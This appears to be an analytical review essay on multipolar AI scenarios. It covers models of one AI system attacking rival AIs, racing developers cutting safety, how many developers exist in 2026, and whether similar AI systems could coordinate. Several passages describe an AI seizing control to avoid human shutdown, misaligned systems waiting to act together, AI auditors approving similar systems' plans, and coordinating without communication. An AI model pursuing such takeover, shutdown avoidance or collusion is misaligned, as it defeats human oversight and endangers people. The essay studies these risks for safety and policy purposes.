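People could therefore discourage an attack by making failure worse or restraint better for the leader. But a leader that put its chance of success at 92%, as in the earlier illustration, would still attack in the first three cases. It would hold back only if people did both. If failure were no worse than restraint, the leader would attack however small its chance of success.

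Making failure worse deters a leader from attacking only if the leader can avoid the added harm by holding back. If a catastrophe is equally likely whatever the leader does, and so lowers all three values by 5, the threshold does not move. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds the same in a model of two developers racing to deploy AGI. The harm from a global disaster enters both the leader's and the follower's payoffs and cancels out, so even an enormous shared disaster does not deter them. A ruinous war between AI systems would deter an attack only if attacking made that war more likely.

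AI systems that care little about the distant future have more reason for restraint. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI system that earns a fixed reward at each step and can seize control from humans who might otherwise shut it down. Suppose the chance of shutdown is 1% per step. If the system values each step's reward 99% as much as the previous step's, it does better by seizing control unless the penalty for doing so exceeds about 49 steps' worth of reward. If it values each step's reward only 90% as much, it does worse by seizing control, even with no penalty beyond the one step of reward it misses during the attempt. Saklakov assumes that the attempt always succeeds and proves nothing about several AI systems, but how much a system values future reward should matter in much the same way between rivals.

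The laggard's choice is simpler. If the leader attacks, a defence that comes too late is as bad as none, so the laggard has little to lose by trying. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect it to defend itself even if it thinks it will probably be too slow.

If either system can also attack or defend, the laggard's attack succeeds against a leader that is building a defence only if the lag plus the time needed to attack is shorter than the time needed to build the defence. The laggard also risks destruction if the leader attacks first, so it will rarely try. The leader has little reason to defend itself instead of attacking if it thinks a failed attack would leave it no worse off than a successful defence, since both would end in a standoff.

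### Uncertain leaders and many rivals

A system that doesn't know whether it is ahead has more reason to be careful. Suppose its attack would have a 0.9 chance of success if it is ahead and a 0.1 chance if it is behind, and it considers the two equally likely. Its overall chance of success is 0.5, too low to justify an attack when the threshold is 0.6. A rival may also already be ahead and preparing to attack, which makes defence more valuable.

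That reasoning works only if defence is fast enough to protect a system. Suppose attack takes 10 days, defence takes 50 and the lag is 5. The laggard can attack on day 15, before even the leader has finished its defence. A system that defends itself will therefore be destroyed if the other attacks, whichever is ahead, while a system that attacks has at least an even chance of being first. Uncertainty about which is ahead then gives both systems a reason to attack.

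Having more rivals also makes a complete victory harder, because the attacker has to divide its resources and beat each rival's defence. If it has an independent 0.9 chance of beating each of five rivals, its chance of beating all five is about 0.59. Extra rivals make less difference if they are alike. For example, if they all run software with the same flaw, one attack might work on all of them, and the attacker's chance could stay close to 0.9.

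In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), language models played repeated games in which any player could attack. Of the 65 games with several players that ended in war, 51 had more than one attacker in the same period, compared with about half of the wars in the basic two-player games. More players may therefore lead to more attacks at once, even if no single attacker can defeat everyone. However, the agents were far from superintelligent, and these figures cover only games that ended in war, so they don't show whether more players made war more common.

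### What Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein propose

They suggest eight ways to make it more likely that several AI systems survive.

| Proposal | How it works | What it changes in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Defence head start | Developers find and fix flaws in their systems before takeoff | Shortens defence time |
| More developers | More projects fill the gaps between leading systems | Shortens lag time |
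| Limited resources | AI systems get less to work with | Lengthens attack time, and perhaps defence time |
| Less information | Systems know less about their rivals' capabilities | Lowers the leader's estimate of its chance of success |
| Weaker incentives | Developers build systems that gain little from unlimited power or the distant future | Narrows the gap between victory and restraint |
| Costly failure | A failed attack brings sanctions, lost trade or a long war | Lowers the value of failure |
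| Uncertain position | Systems don't know whether they are ahead | Lowers the expected value of attacking and raises that of defending |
| More diversity | Systems have different weaknesses | Lengthens the time needed to attack all of them |

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that two of these proposals might not improve safety overall. Adding developers makes it harder for humanity to decide never to build power-seeking AGI, and harder to detect and disable such systems if someone builds them. If systems are diverse, an alignment method that works on one could fail on another. Both proposals could therefore keep more AI systems competing while making each more likely to threaten people.

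They are more confident about damaging failure and the two kinds of uncertainty. They also think some of the other measures would be useful regardless of polarity. For instance, automatic repair of software flaws could make it harder for a misaligned system to disempower people, and limited resources could slow AI research and give people longer to respond to dangers.

These measures could backfire. A developer that hardens its AI system against rivals could also make the system harder for outsiders to disable if it turns out to be misaligned. And a developer careless enough to release a misaligned system might not adopt measures that need skill and restraint, such as limiting its systems' goals.

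### What if the systems can bargain?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave bargaining out of the model because a laggard has no reason to make concessions to a leader that could still attack it afterwards (the commitment problem). *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that advanced AI systems might be able to make credible commitments that humans can't, which would weaken this reasoning.

Bargaining could reverse the effect of at least one proposal, hiding information. Hiding information may discourage an attack when the leader can only attack or hold back. But if the two sides can make deals, ignorance of each other's strength can cause a war. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge this in a footnote, yet they expect the benefits of uncertainty to survive changes to the model's assumptions. They give no version of the model with bargaining to support this.

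There appears to be no published version of the paper that settles the matter. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's online text is still marked as a draft, and the Center for AI Safety's profile of Simon Goldstein lists it without a journal. Goldstein (2025) has since published *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* in *AI and Society*, which uses a bargaining model and argues that conflict between AI and humanity is especially likely to involve mistaken estimates of strength and promises that neither side can trust. That paper does not revise the timing model, which he and Kirk-Giannini had already judged a poor fit for wars between AI systems and people.

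### What if one attack doesn't settle it?

The model has only one round, and a completed defence stops every later attack. In reality, a laggard that survived could strike back, perhaps against a leader that had spent all its time preparing to attack. The leader should therefore give more weight to defence than the model implies. But a leader that held back today could still attack next month if its advantage grew, so survivors would have to keep improving their defences.

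A known end to the contest may also make systems more aggressive. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, every game ended in war when the agents knew it would last exactly ten periods. Players have little reason to hold back when no later rounds remain, which is always the case in a one-round model. Letting the agents communicate made simultaneous attacks less common.

### What if an early attack can fail?

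The model also assumes that an attack always succeeds if it comes before the defence is ready and always fails if it comes after. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest an alternative in which the chance of success depends on the resources each side commits. If the leader commits *C*<sub>1</sub> units of compute to the conflict and the laggard commits *C*<sub>2</sub>, the leader's chance of winning could be:

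***C*<sub>1</sub><sup>*m*</sup> / (*C*<sub>1</sub><sup>*m*</sup> + *C*<sub>2</sub><sup>*m*</sup>)**

The exponent *m* measures how strongly an advantage in compute affects the result. A leader with twice as much compute as its rival has a 67% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 80% if *m* is 2 and 94% if *m* is 4. With a threshold of 90%, it would attack only if *m* is 4. Nobody knows what *m* would be for AI systems, and it might differ between a cyberattack and a war with physical weapons.

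When relative strength matters, the shape of takeoff matters too. Bostrom imagined two projects six months apart, each needing nine months to reach a crossover point after which progress speeds up, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader would reach strong superintelligence three months before the follower reached the crossover. In the simple timing model, this is only a six-month lag, but it would give the leader a far larger advantage in strength than the same lag would in a steadier takeoff.

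The threat of retaliation could also stop a leader that is well ahead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that a leader could gain a decisive advantage over nuclear-armed states only by reducing the expected harm from retaliation to an acceptable level, which would be technically very demanding. These states already have their weapons, so their defence does not depend on a second AI system taking off. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence, since states can keep their command systems physically separate from outside networks.

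IAPS also argues that if the United States were leading and takeoff took months to years, China would probably have time to notice and respond. A slower takeoff gives people more time to prepare, provided they notice that it has begun and can build defences without an AGI of their own. Suppose they begin strengthening their defences when the leader's takeoff begins, and need 200 days to finish. If takeoff lasts 30 days and the leader needs another 100 to attack, the attack comes on day 130 and succeeds. If takeoff lasts 150 days, the attack comes on day 250, when the defences are ready.

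## Does the number of independent developers change the outcome?

Governments and investors change the number of AI developers when they help a new one start or let two merge. An extra developer tends to shorten the leader's head start, but it also gives every developer a reason to hurry, and hurrying makes them more likely to release misaligned systems. A crowded field may therefore produce several AI powers that are all unsafe for people.

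### More developers, shorter leads

Suppose the capabilities of *n* developers are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1. Their capabilities divide the scale into *n* + 1 intervals, counting the one below the weakest developer and the one above the strongest. These intervals all have the same average length, so the expected gap between the leader and the runner-up is 1/(*n* + 1). That is a third of the scale for two developers and a sixth for five.

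The actual gap is often much longer or shorter than the average, so it helps to calculate how often it would be long enough to be dangerous. Suppose the whole scale represents 12 months of progress and attack takes three months longer than defence. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's timing model, the leader is then the only survivor if it is more than three months ahead. With *n* developers, the chance that the gap exceeds a fraction *g* of the scale is (1 − *g*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Three months is a quarter of the scale, so the chance is 0.75<sup>*n*</sup>, or 56% with two developers, 24% with five and 6% with ten.

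A newcomer changes the size of the lead only if it ranks first or second. In this example, a fifth developer has a two in five chance of ranking that high. In reality the chance is probably smaller, because new companies usually start well behind. A government that wanted to shorten the lead might therefore achieve more by helping the runner-up than by paying for a new developer. The example also assumes that newcomers can't go beyond the top of the scale, but one with an unusual approach could jump far ahead and lengthen the lead.

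### Why a crowded race may be less safe

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that can get ahead by neglecting safety. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and µ, and then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety level, builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can gain a lot by neglecting safety when µ is small.

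Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Suppose one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now less safe by ε. Teams stop cutting safety when these effects balance, at *se*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives:

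***s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)**, up to a maximum of 1

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams competing to build the first powerful AI, where skimping on safety speeds a team up but makes disaster more likely if it wins. Suppose that skill and skimping on safety can affect a team's speed equally, that each team values a rival's safe win half as much as its own, and that no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. In the model, two teams then both choose full safety, while five teams each choose a safety level of 0.4 out of 1, which makes the chance of disaster 60%. A team in the larger race has less to lose by cutting corners, because it probably wouldn't have won otherwise.

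If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, but it can be careful only in proportion to its lead. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead, enmity is 0.5 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The runner-up could overtake it only by choosing a safety level below 0.2, which would leave it with less than a 20% chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the runner-up, so it doesn't try to overtake. It would try if the leader were any more careful. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to 1. A short lead therefore makes the winner of this race less careful, even though it also protects a laggard from attack.

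Armstrong and colleagues also solve a case in which each team knows only its own capability. With enmity at 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 6, two teams | µ = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

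The race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous, but they can make it safer when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams cut corners on safety, so the winner is careless only if every team is weak. When µ, which measures how much capability matters, is 6, a team in a two-team race cuts corners if its capability is below 1.5, and the chance that both teams fall below that is 1 in 16. With five teams the cut-off rises to 3, but the chance that all five fall below it is only 1 in 32. At the level of enmity in this example, five teams are safer than two once µ exceeds about 3.8.

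Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge would usually help. Splitting them up would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams somehow didn't know each other's capabilities. Their result on information also suggests a drawback to independent inspectors. Published measurements of strength might help AI powers avoid a war, but could make developers less careful while they are still racing.

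### What later models change

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, prioritizing safety makes a team fall behind in the race but requires no money. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the industry's total resources stay the same but are split among more firms, the firms together spend less on safety and more on speed.

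Their model also has a critical number of firms, below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. With more firms than that, they race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources in the model always brings AGI sooner, but can make it safer if there are few enough firms.

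*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a similar race numerically. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to devote to making its AI more capable. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Labs | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
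|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 95%, the most the model allows | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Any number, under one binding rule on pace | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The figures for three labs are assumptions. Gan took the length and the risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to them, so only the changes from that starting point are results. If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule still lowers it to about 4%, but there is much less risk to remove.

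Gan assumes that an extra lab adds no danger at a given pace, so risk rises only because labs move faster. With more labs, each one causes a smaller share of the total danger and can take the prize from more rivals, so it gains less by slowing down. In a variant where every lab adds a fixed danger of its own, labs may slow down as others join. Total risk still rises with each added lab, up to five, the most Gan tested.

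The size of the lead may matter as much as the number of labs. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes a strategy for two firms in which the follower always races. The leader advances a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. Gan reports that Fudenberg and Koh found this pacing harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities. If so, secrecy may be less helpful than it looks in *Racing to the Precipice*.

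A long lead could also make trailing developers reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who fell behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. That result is exploratory, and a laboratory game is very different from decision-making in a company. Still, Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's safety, and a desperate trailing developer could cause a disaster too.

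In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that competition may lead firms to delay entering a market so that they can learn from their rivals' experiments. They also find that firms are more likely to race to release systems too early when their technologies are more alike. A newcomer that copies the leader may therefore be worse for safety than one with its own approach.

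In most of these models, more developers mean more risk, but the models assume that being first brings a large prize and that safety slows a developer down. There is less evidence about how strong these pressures are in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind faster rivals. It also notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, although little is known about how well these work in the long term.

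### How many developers are there in 2026?

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Only 8 developers have models that offer the best performance available at some price, up from 2 three years earlier. These eight include large technology companies and newer AI specialists. The overwhelming majority of leading models come from the United States or China.

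Developers tend to stay in this leading group for only a few months at a time. That suggests short leads, but it is a poor measure of how far other developers lag behind, because a cheap model of middling ability can qualify. The count also covers only models that customers can use, and a developer might have a much stronger system in its own laboratory. The OECD already sees a risk that selective access to the most capable models will favour large companies.

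Counting the developers also overstates their independence. In 2023, three companies held 74% of the cloud market, and Nvidia held 90% of the market for the graphics chips that run most AI. Some large technology companies rent data centres to other developers while building their own models, so they could favour their own AI over their customers'. A merger removes a developer, and a partnership can have much the same effect if one company controls its partner's compute or gets the partner's best models first.

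Shared research also reduces independence. If five developers formed two groups, and the members of each group pooled all their findings, the expected gap between the groups would be a third of the scale in the earlier example, the same as for two separate developers.

### What could reduce the number

Training a leading model costs about the same however many customers use it, which favours large developers. Suppose training one costs $10 billion and all the developers together can earn $60 billion from their models after running costs. At most six can break even. If training costs rise to $30 billion and earnings stay the same, only two can. Higher training costs need not reduce the number of developers if demand grows enough. But investment is already very large. The OECD reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and expects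 them to spend $660 billion in 2026.

Large developers have other advantages. They can use customer data to improve their models, which attracts more customers. They can also sell AI together with products people already use. The OECD compares the danger to what happened with search engines and social media, where competition gradually weakened.

AI that does AI research could add to these advantages, but it wouldn't necessarily lengthen the lag. Suppose two developers' capabilities both double every six months, and one developer is six months behind. The leader is always twice as capable and the absolute gap keeps growing, but the follower reaches each level six months after the leader. The lag grows only if the leader has something the follower will lack when it reaches the same stage, such as extra chips bought with the leader's profits. The lag shrinks if the follower can copy the leader's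 discoveries.

People disagree about whether a leading developer would keep its discoveries to itself. One view is that a developer that refuses to sell its technology will have less money for chips, so it will fall behind developers that trade with each other. The opposing view is that rich investors or a parent company can support a secretive developer for years, and that one company can keep secrets better than the rest of the economy. The disagreement is partly about how fast AI will progress. Secrecy seems unlikely to benefit a developer over decades, but two or three years of it may be enough if progress is very fast. A government could pay for secrecy for longer than most companies could.

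### One Western project or several?

Governments could also reduce the number of developers on purpose. In 2024, a commission of the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson think it very unclear whether centralising Western development would be good or bad, but tentatively guess that it would be bad.

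A single project would have no Western rivals to race against, but Hadshar and Davidson doubt that this would help much, because regulation could slow a race between several projects and teams inside one project might still compete. Competition can also reward safety, since developers scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and sell safer products if customers can tell the difference.

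The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling Western compute could lengthen the American lead, which would give the United States more time to pause when its systems became dangerous. But a large public project might be bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might respond by centralising its own work or trying harder to steal the model. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet, so on their view an American crash programme could prompt it to start racing.

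Hadshar and Davidson are most worried about concentrated power. With several projects, outsiders have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and each developer has a commercial reason to sell its best systems instead of keeping them. A single project would remove both checks and would probably work more closely with the government. Someone inside it might find it easier to give the AI a secret loyalty to one person or group. The founders could build in checks and balances, but the project might ignore them once it was powerful enough. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government.

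Some critics reply that Hadshar and Davidson overlook the most important effect, which is that a single project would greatly slow progress. Others compare each new project to a draw from an urn of aligned and misaligned AI systems. If each project has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of five projects causes one is about 41%.

The effect of adding developers depends on whether one misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe. If one aligned system could protect everyone, more projects would help. If each project has an even chance of building an aligned system, a single project fails half the time, while five independent projects all fail only 1 time in 32. Projects that use the same methods would tend to succeed or fail together, so in practice five projects would probably differ less from one than five independent projects would.

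A compromise would have a closely monitored public project do only pre-training, the large initial stage that gives a model most of its abilities. Private companies would then adapt the model and compete to sell it. No Western developer could get ahead by training a larger model, and the public project would have no products through which to profit from its position. However, the companies' systems would all be built from the same model, so they might share its flaws and perhaps its aims.

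Several countries could also own a project together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) weighs the case for this, and a related Forethought discussion considers a US-led coalition modelled on Intelsat, through which many countries shared communications satellites. The coalition would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than as a weapon or a scientific experiment. Sharing ownership might ease the fear that one country will dominate, but the project would still be one developer, and a misaligned system would be no less dangerous to the member countries because they built it together.

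### Antitrust, open models and licences

Competition authorities usually try to keep markets open to new firms, and they can block mergers or stop a cloud company from favouring its own AI. The race models often support the opposite approach. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some conditions, and Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors while giving the remaining ones enough resources for both safety and progress. The OECD, which is mainly concerned with prices and innovation, warns that intervening early may harm innovation, while intervening late may leave concentration too entrenched to undo.

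An antitrust authority can treat different kinds of deals differently. It could stop a cloud company from buying a rival developer but still let competitors agree on safety standards. Gan suggests separating agreements on safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord under which they will meet regularly to set safety standards, and Gan notes that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

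Open release could reduce the incentive to race without changing the number of developers. In Gan's model, if every lab immediately published all its findings about capabilities, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the binding rule. In practice, developers publish late, keep some research private and can't prevent foreign rivals from reading the rest.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a more limited form of release. Armilla's *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models* argues that they increase the number of people running models more than the number developing them, because people who modify them still depend on the original training run. They can still shorten leads, because if the best open model is six months behind the leader, anyone with enough chips is at most six months behind too. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture*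 proposes that middle powers jointly build an open model one or two steps behind the best, to keep the race competitive. But nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, even if it turns out to be misaligned.

Licensing could admit only a few developers, or it could admit any developer that met a minimum safety standard. In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, requiring every team to maintain a safety level of at least 0.9 keeps the chance of disaster to at most 10%, however many teams take part. Regulators would need a reliable way to measure safety, which the model assumes they have. Meeting the standard may also cost so much that only large companies can afford it. The Civitas Institute argues that barriers created by regulation leave a market as stagnant as those created by mergers. It has more confidence in informed customers, helped by laws such as California's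 SB 53, which requires AI companies to disclose some safety information.

### Developers are not AI powers

None of these policies determines how many AI powers there will be. The eight leading developers could become two powers if the American and Chinese governments each took over their own developers in a crisis, or a single power if the developers' AI systems united against people.

A new developer doesn't always add an independent power. A start-up that adapts the leader's model and runs it in the leader's data centres probably wouldn't oppose the leader in a serious dispute, because the leader could switch off the start-up's systems. A laboratory in a hostile state, with its own chips and training methods, probably would oppose the leader. But if both that laboratory's systems and the leader's were misaligned, hostility between their governments might not stop the systems from cooperating.

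## Does training AI systems differently keep them from acting together?

Two laboratories in hostile countries may still build very similar AI systems. According to a 2020 argument, the first powerful AI systems will probably be so alike that they can coordinate easily, and either all of them or none will be aligned.

The argument rests mostly on cost. Training an advanced system costs far more than running it, so a developer that has trained one can run many copies, and most organisations will rent a copy instead of training their own system. A government that distrusts foreign AI may pay for its own system, but the government will probably copy a method that has already worked because a failed training run would be so expensive. Developers will also use their first systems to help build the next ones, which may inherit the first systems' alignment or misalignment. Less cautious developers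 will start training systems once it gets cheaper, but their systems will be much weaker than the best ones by then.

If this is right, aligned and misaligned systems will rarely exist at the same time, so people can't count on an aligned system to protect them. People may also get less warning. A lone misaligned system might act before it can succeed, because it expects a rival to act first or its developer to replace it. Misaligned systems with the same goals could wait until they can succeed together.

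Critics argue that systems built with the same algorithms may still differ in alignment, because developers may fine-tune them (train them further for particular tasks) on different data. Defenders reply that fine-tuning only directs a general system at a task, without changing its ultimate goals. Later evidence counts against that reply. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning a model to write insecure code made it misaligned far outside programming, so two versions of one model can differ in alignment.

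Critics also point out that people have very similar brains and still fail to reach bargains. And an early system may deceive people clumsily and get caught, even if it closely resembles the others.

### Errors, values and decisions

AI systems can resemble each other in their errors, their values and how they reach decisions. Each kind of similarity has a different effect on whether they act together.

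AI systems that make the same errors fail on the same inputs. This weakens the checks that people rely on, though it doesn't give the systems a common purpose. An AI auditor that shares another system's blind spots will approve its dangerous plans, and the result may look like collusion even though neither system intended it.

Shared values unite systems unless each system wants the same thing for itself, as in the earlier example of the forest. Philosophers call such values indexical because they refer to whoever holds them, just as the word "I" refers to whoever says it.

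Systems that decide the same way may act together even when their interests conflict and they can't communicate. The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma between copies.

### A copy's choice as evidence

In the game from earlier, both players get 2 points if they cooperate and nothing if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player loses 1. The earlier programs cooperated by reading each other's code. Now suppose that two players can't read each other's code or talk, but each knows that the other is an exact copy of itself in exactly the same position. The same reasoning will lead both to the same choice. The only possible results are then 2 points each or nothing each, so cooperating looks better, and the players need no promise, monitoring or court to do it.

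Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Causal decision theory recommends choosing based on what a choice causes. One copy can't change what the other does, and defecting earns one more point either way, so a causal reasoner defects. Evidential decision theory also counts what a choice reveals, and cooperating is excellent evidence that the other copy is cooperating too. Being identical guarantees that two copies make the same choice, but if they follow causal decision theory, they will both defect and get nothing.

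The evidential argument also works for systems that are merely similar, up to a point. Let *q* be the chance that the other player makes the same choice. Cooperating is then worth 2*q* − (1 − *q*) = 3*q* − 1 and defecting is worth 3(1 − *q*), so cooperating is better when:

***q* > 2/3**

If two systems match 80% of the time, cooperating is worth 1.4 points and defecting 0.6, but if they match only 60% of the time, cooperating is worth 0.8 and defecting 1.2. Different training could therefore break this kind of cooperation by pushing *q* below the threshold, without making the systems very different.

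Real copies also end up in different positions once they start work. One may serve a government and the other a bank, with different memories and amounts of compute. If one controls 70% of the chips, the two no longer face the same decision about whether to attack, so the stronger copy may attack while the weaker one tries to negotiate.

So AI systems can fight even when they are identical and unite even when they are very different. In the earlier example, the two systems that divided sunny and cold sites both gained from trade because they valued the sites differently. If both had preferred sunny sites equally strongly, they would have had nothing to trade. Giving AI systems different values can therefore make a deal between them possible, including one at people's expense.

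### How alike are their mistakes?

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so a raw count of agreements exaggerates how alike they are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

**CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

For example, if two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would pick the same wrong answer on another 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, their CAPA score is (80 − 65.3) / (100 − 65.3), or about 0.42. A score of 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would, and a score of 1 means they agree completely. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to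 each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and a preliminary analysis suggested that switching to a different architecture might not be enough to avoid it.

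*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. In a set of 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the models agreed on 42% of such questions, compared with 13% for random guesses. In another set of 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. In the larger set, sharing a base architecture raised agreement by about 8 percentage points, and sharing a developer raised it by about 7. Accurate models agreed more than inaccurate ones even after controlling for these factors. One Google model and one model from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Counting developers may therefore overstate how many distinct models there are.

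Shared mistakes already affect how models judge each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The experiment gave the judges no reason to collude, but they still gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after an adjustment for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 10 points higher on a multiple-choice version of the test.

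Using several models may not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each picked a language model at random, used it to rank the same applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with the 0.3% (0.75<sup>20</sup>) expected if the rankings had been unrelated.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions. A tempting wrong option will attract many models, however different they are. If an answer key is wrong, the most accurate models will give the right answer and all be marked as making the same error, which would exaggerate how much agreement rises with capability. The models in both studies are also well behind today's best, so neither shows whether the trend has continued.

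### Do they want the same things?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500. From these choices they calculated how highly each model valued each outcome. The more capable two models were, the more similar their values, even when they came from different model families.

These were answers to hypothetical questions, and a model's answers depend on the setting. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compared models' preferences across settings such as school essays and social media posts. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes stayed mostly stable, but the rate at which models would trade one outcome for another changed by large factors. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues had 20 models choose tasks and then carry them out, so the choices had consequences. More capable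 models had stronger and more consistent preferences. This makes it more plausible that models have values of some kind, but two models with strong, consistent preferences can still disagree.

The convergence that Mazeika and colleagues found also mixes shared aims with rival ones. One of their outcomes is "You receive a pet parrot". If two models both value this highly, the method counts them as similar, even though each values getting its own parrot. The rivalry hardly matters for parrots, but it would if the outcome were receiving a data centre.

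Another of their tests bears more directly on whether similar systems would side with each other. They scored outcomes by how much each would help AI systems resembling the model to multiply, then checked whether the model preferred high-scoring outcomes. Models showed a moderate preference for them. Mazeika and colleagues call the test preliminary, and it again relied on hypothetical questions. If the preference is real and persists in more powerful systems, their similarity could give them a reason to unite.

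### Do they make the same choices?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They measured how similar the responses were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. For the 25 models they examined closely, the average similarity between two models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

These figures are high partly because any two answers to the same request have a lot in common. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20% to 32% of answers expressing different ideas still had a similarity above 0.8, a threshold that Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of repetition. The original answers passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Neither study collected human answers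 to the same requests, so it is hard to say how unusual the models are.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave 96 prompts to 105 models, usually eight times each, and counted exact matches between their one-word answers. The models said "oak" 95% of the time when asked to name a tree, and "serendipity" 46% of the time when asked to pick any word. Parikh also compared 20 categories with an older survey of American undergraduates. In 18 of them, the models were more concentrated on one answer than the students were. The comparison is rough because the students had each listed several examples.

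Parikh's census gives little support to the idea that models are steadily becoming more alike. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models have become more conventional over successive releases, but several recent Claude models have moved the other way. There is no clear overall trend among models of the same tier. These results are compatible with those of Goel and colleagues, since naming trees depends on habit rather than the knowledge needed to answer hard questions. The results do suggest that models can become more alike in one respect without becoming more alike in another.

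Shared habits might help AI systems coordinate without communicating. People who have to meet in an unfamiliar city without agreeing on a place tend to pick the most obvious landmark. Two answers drawn at random from Parikh's results would both be "oak" about 90% of the time, compared with about 10% for two of the students' answers. Systems that reliably pick the same option could settle on the same moment to act, or the same place to leave a message. This is speculative, because the models were not trying to match each other and giving the same one-word answer is much simpler than coordinating a plan.

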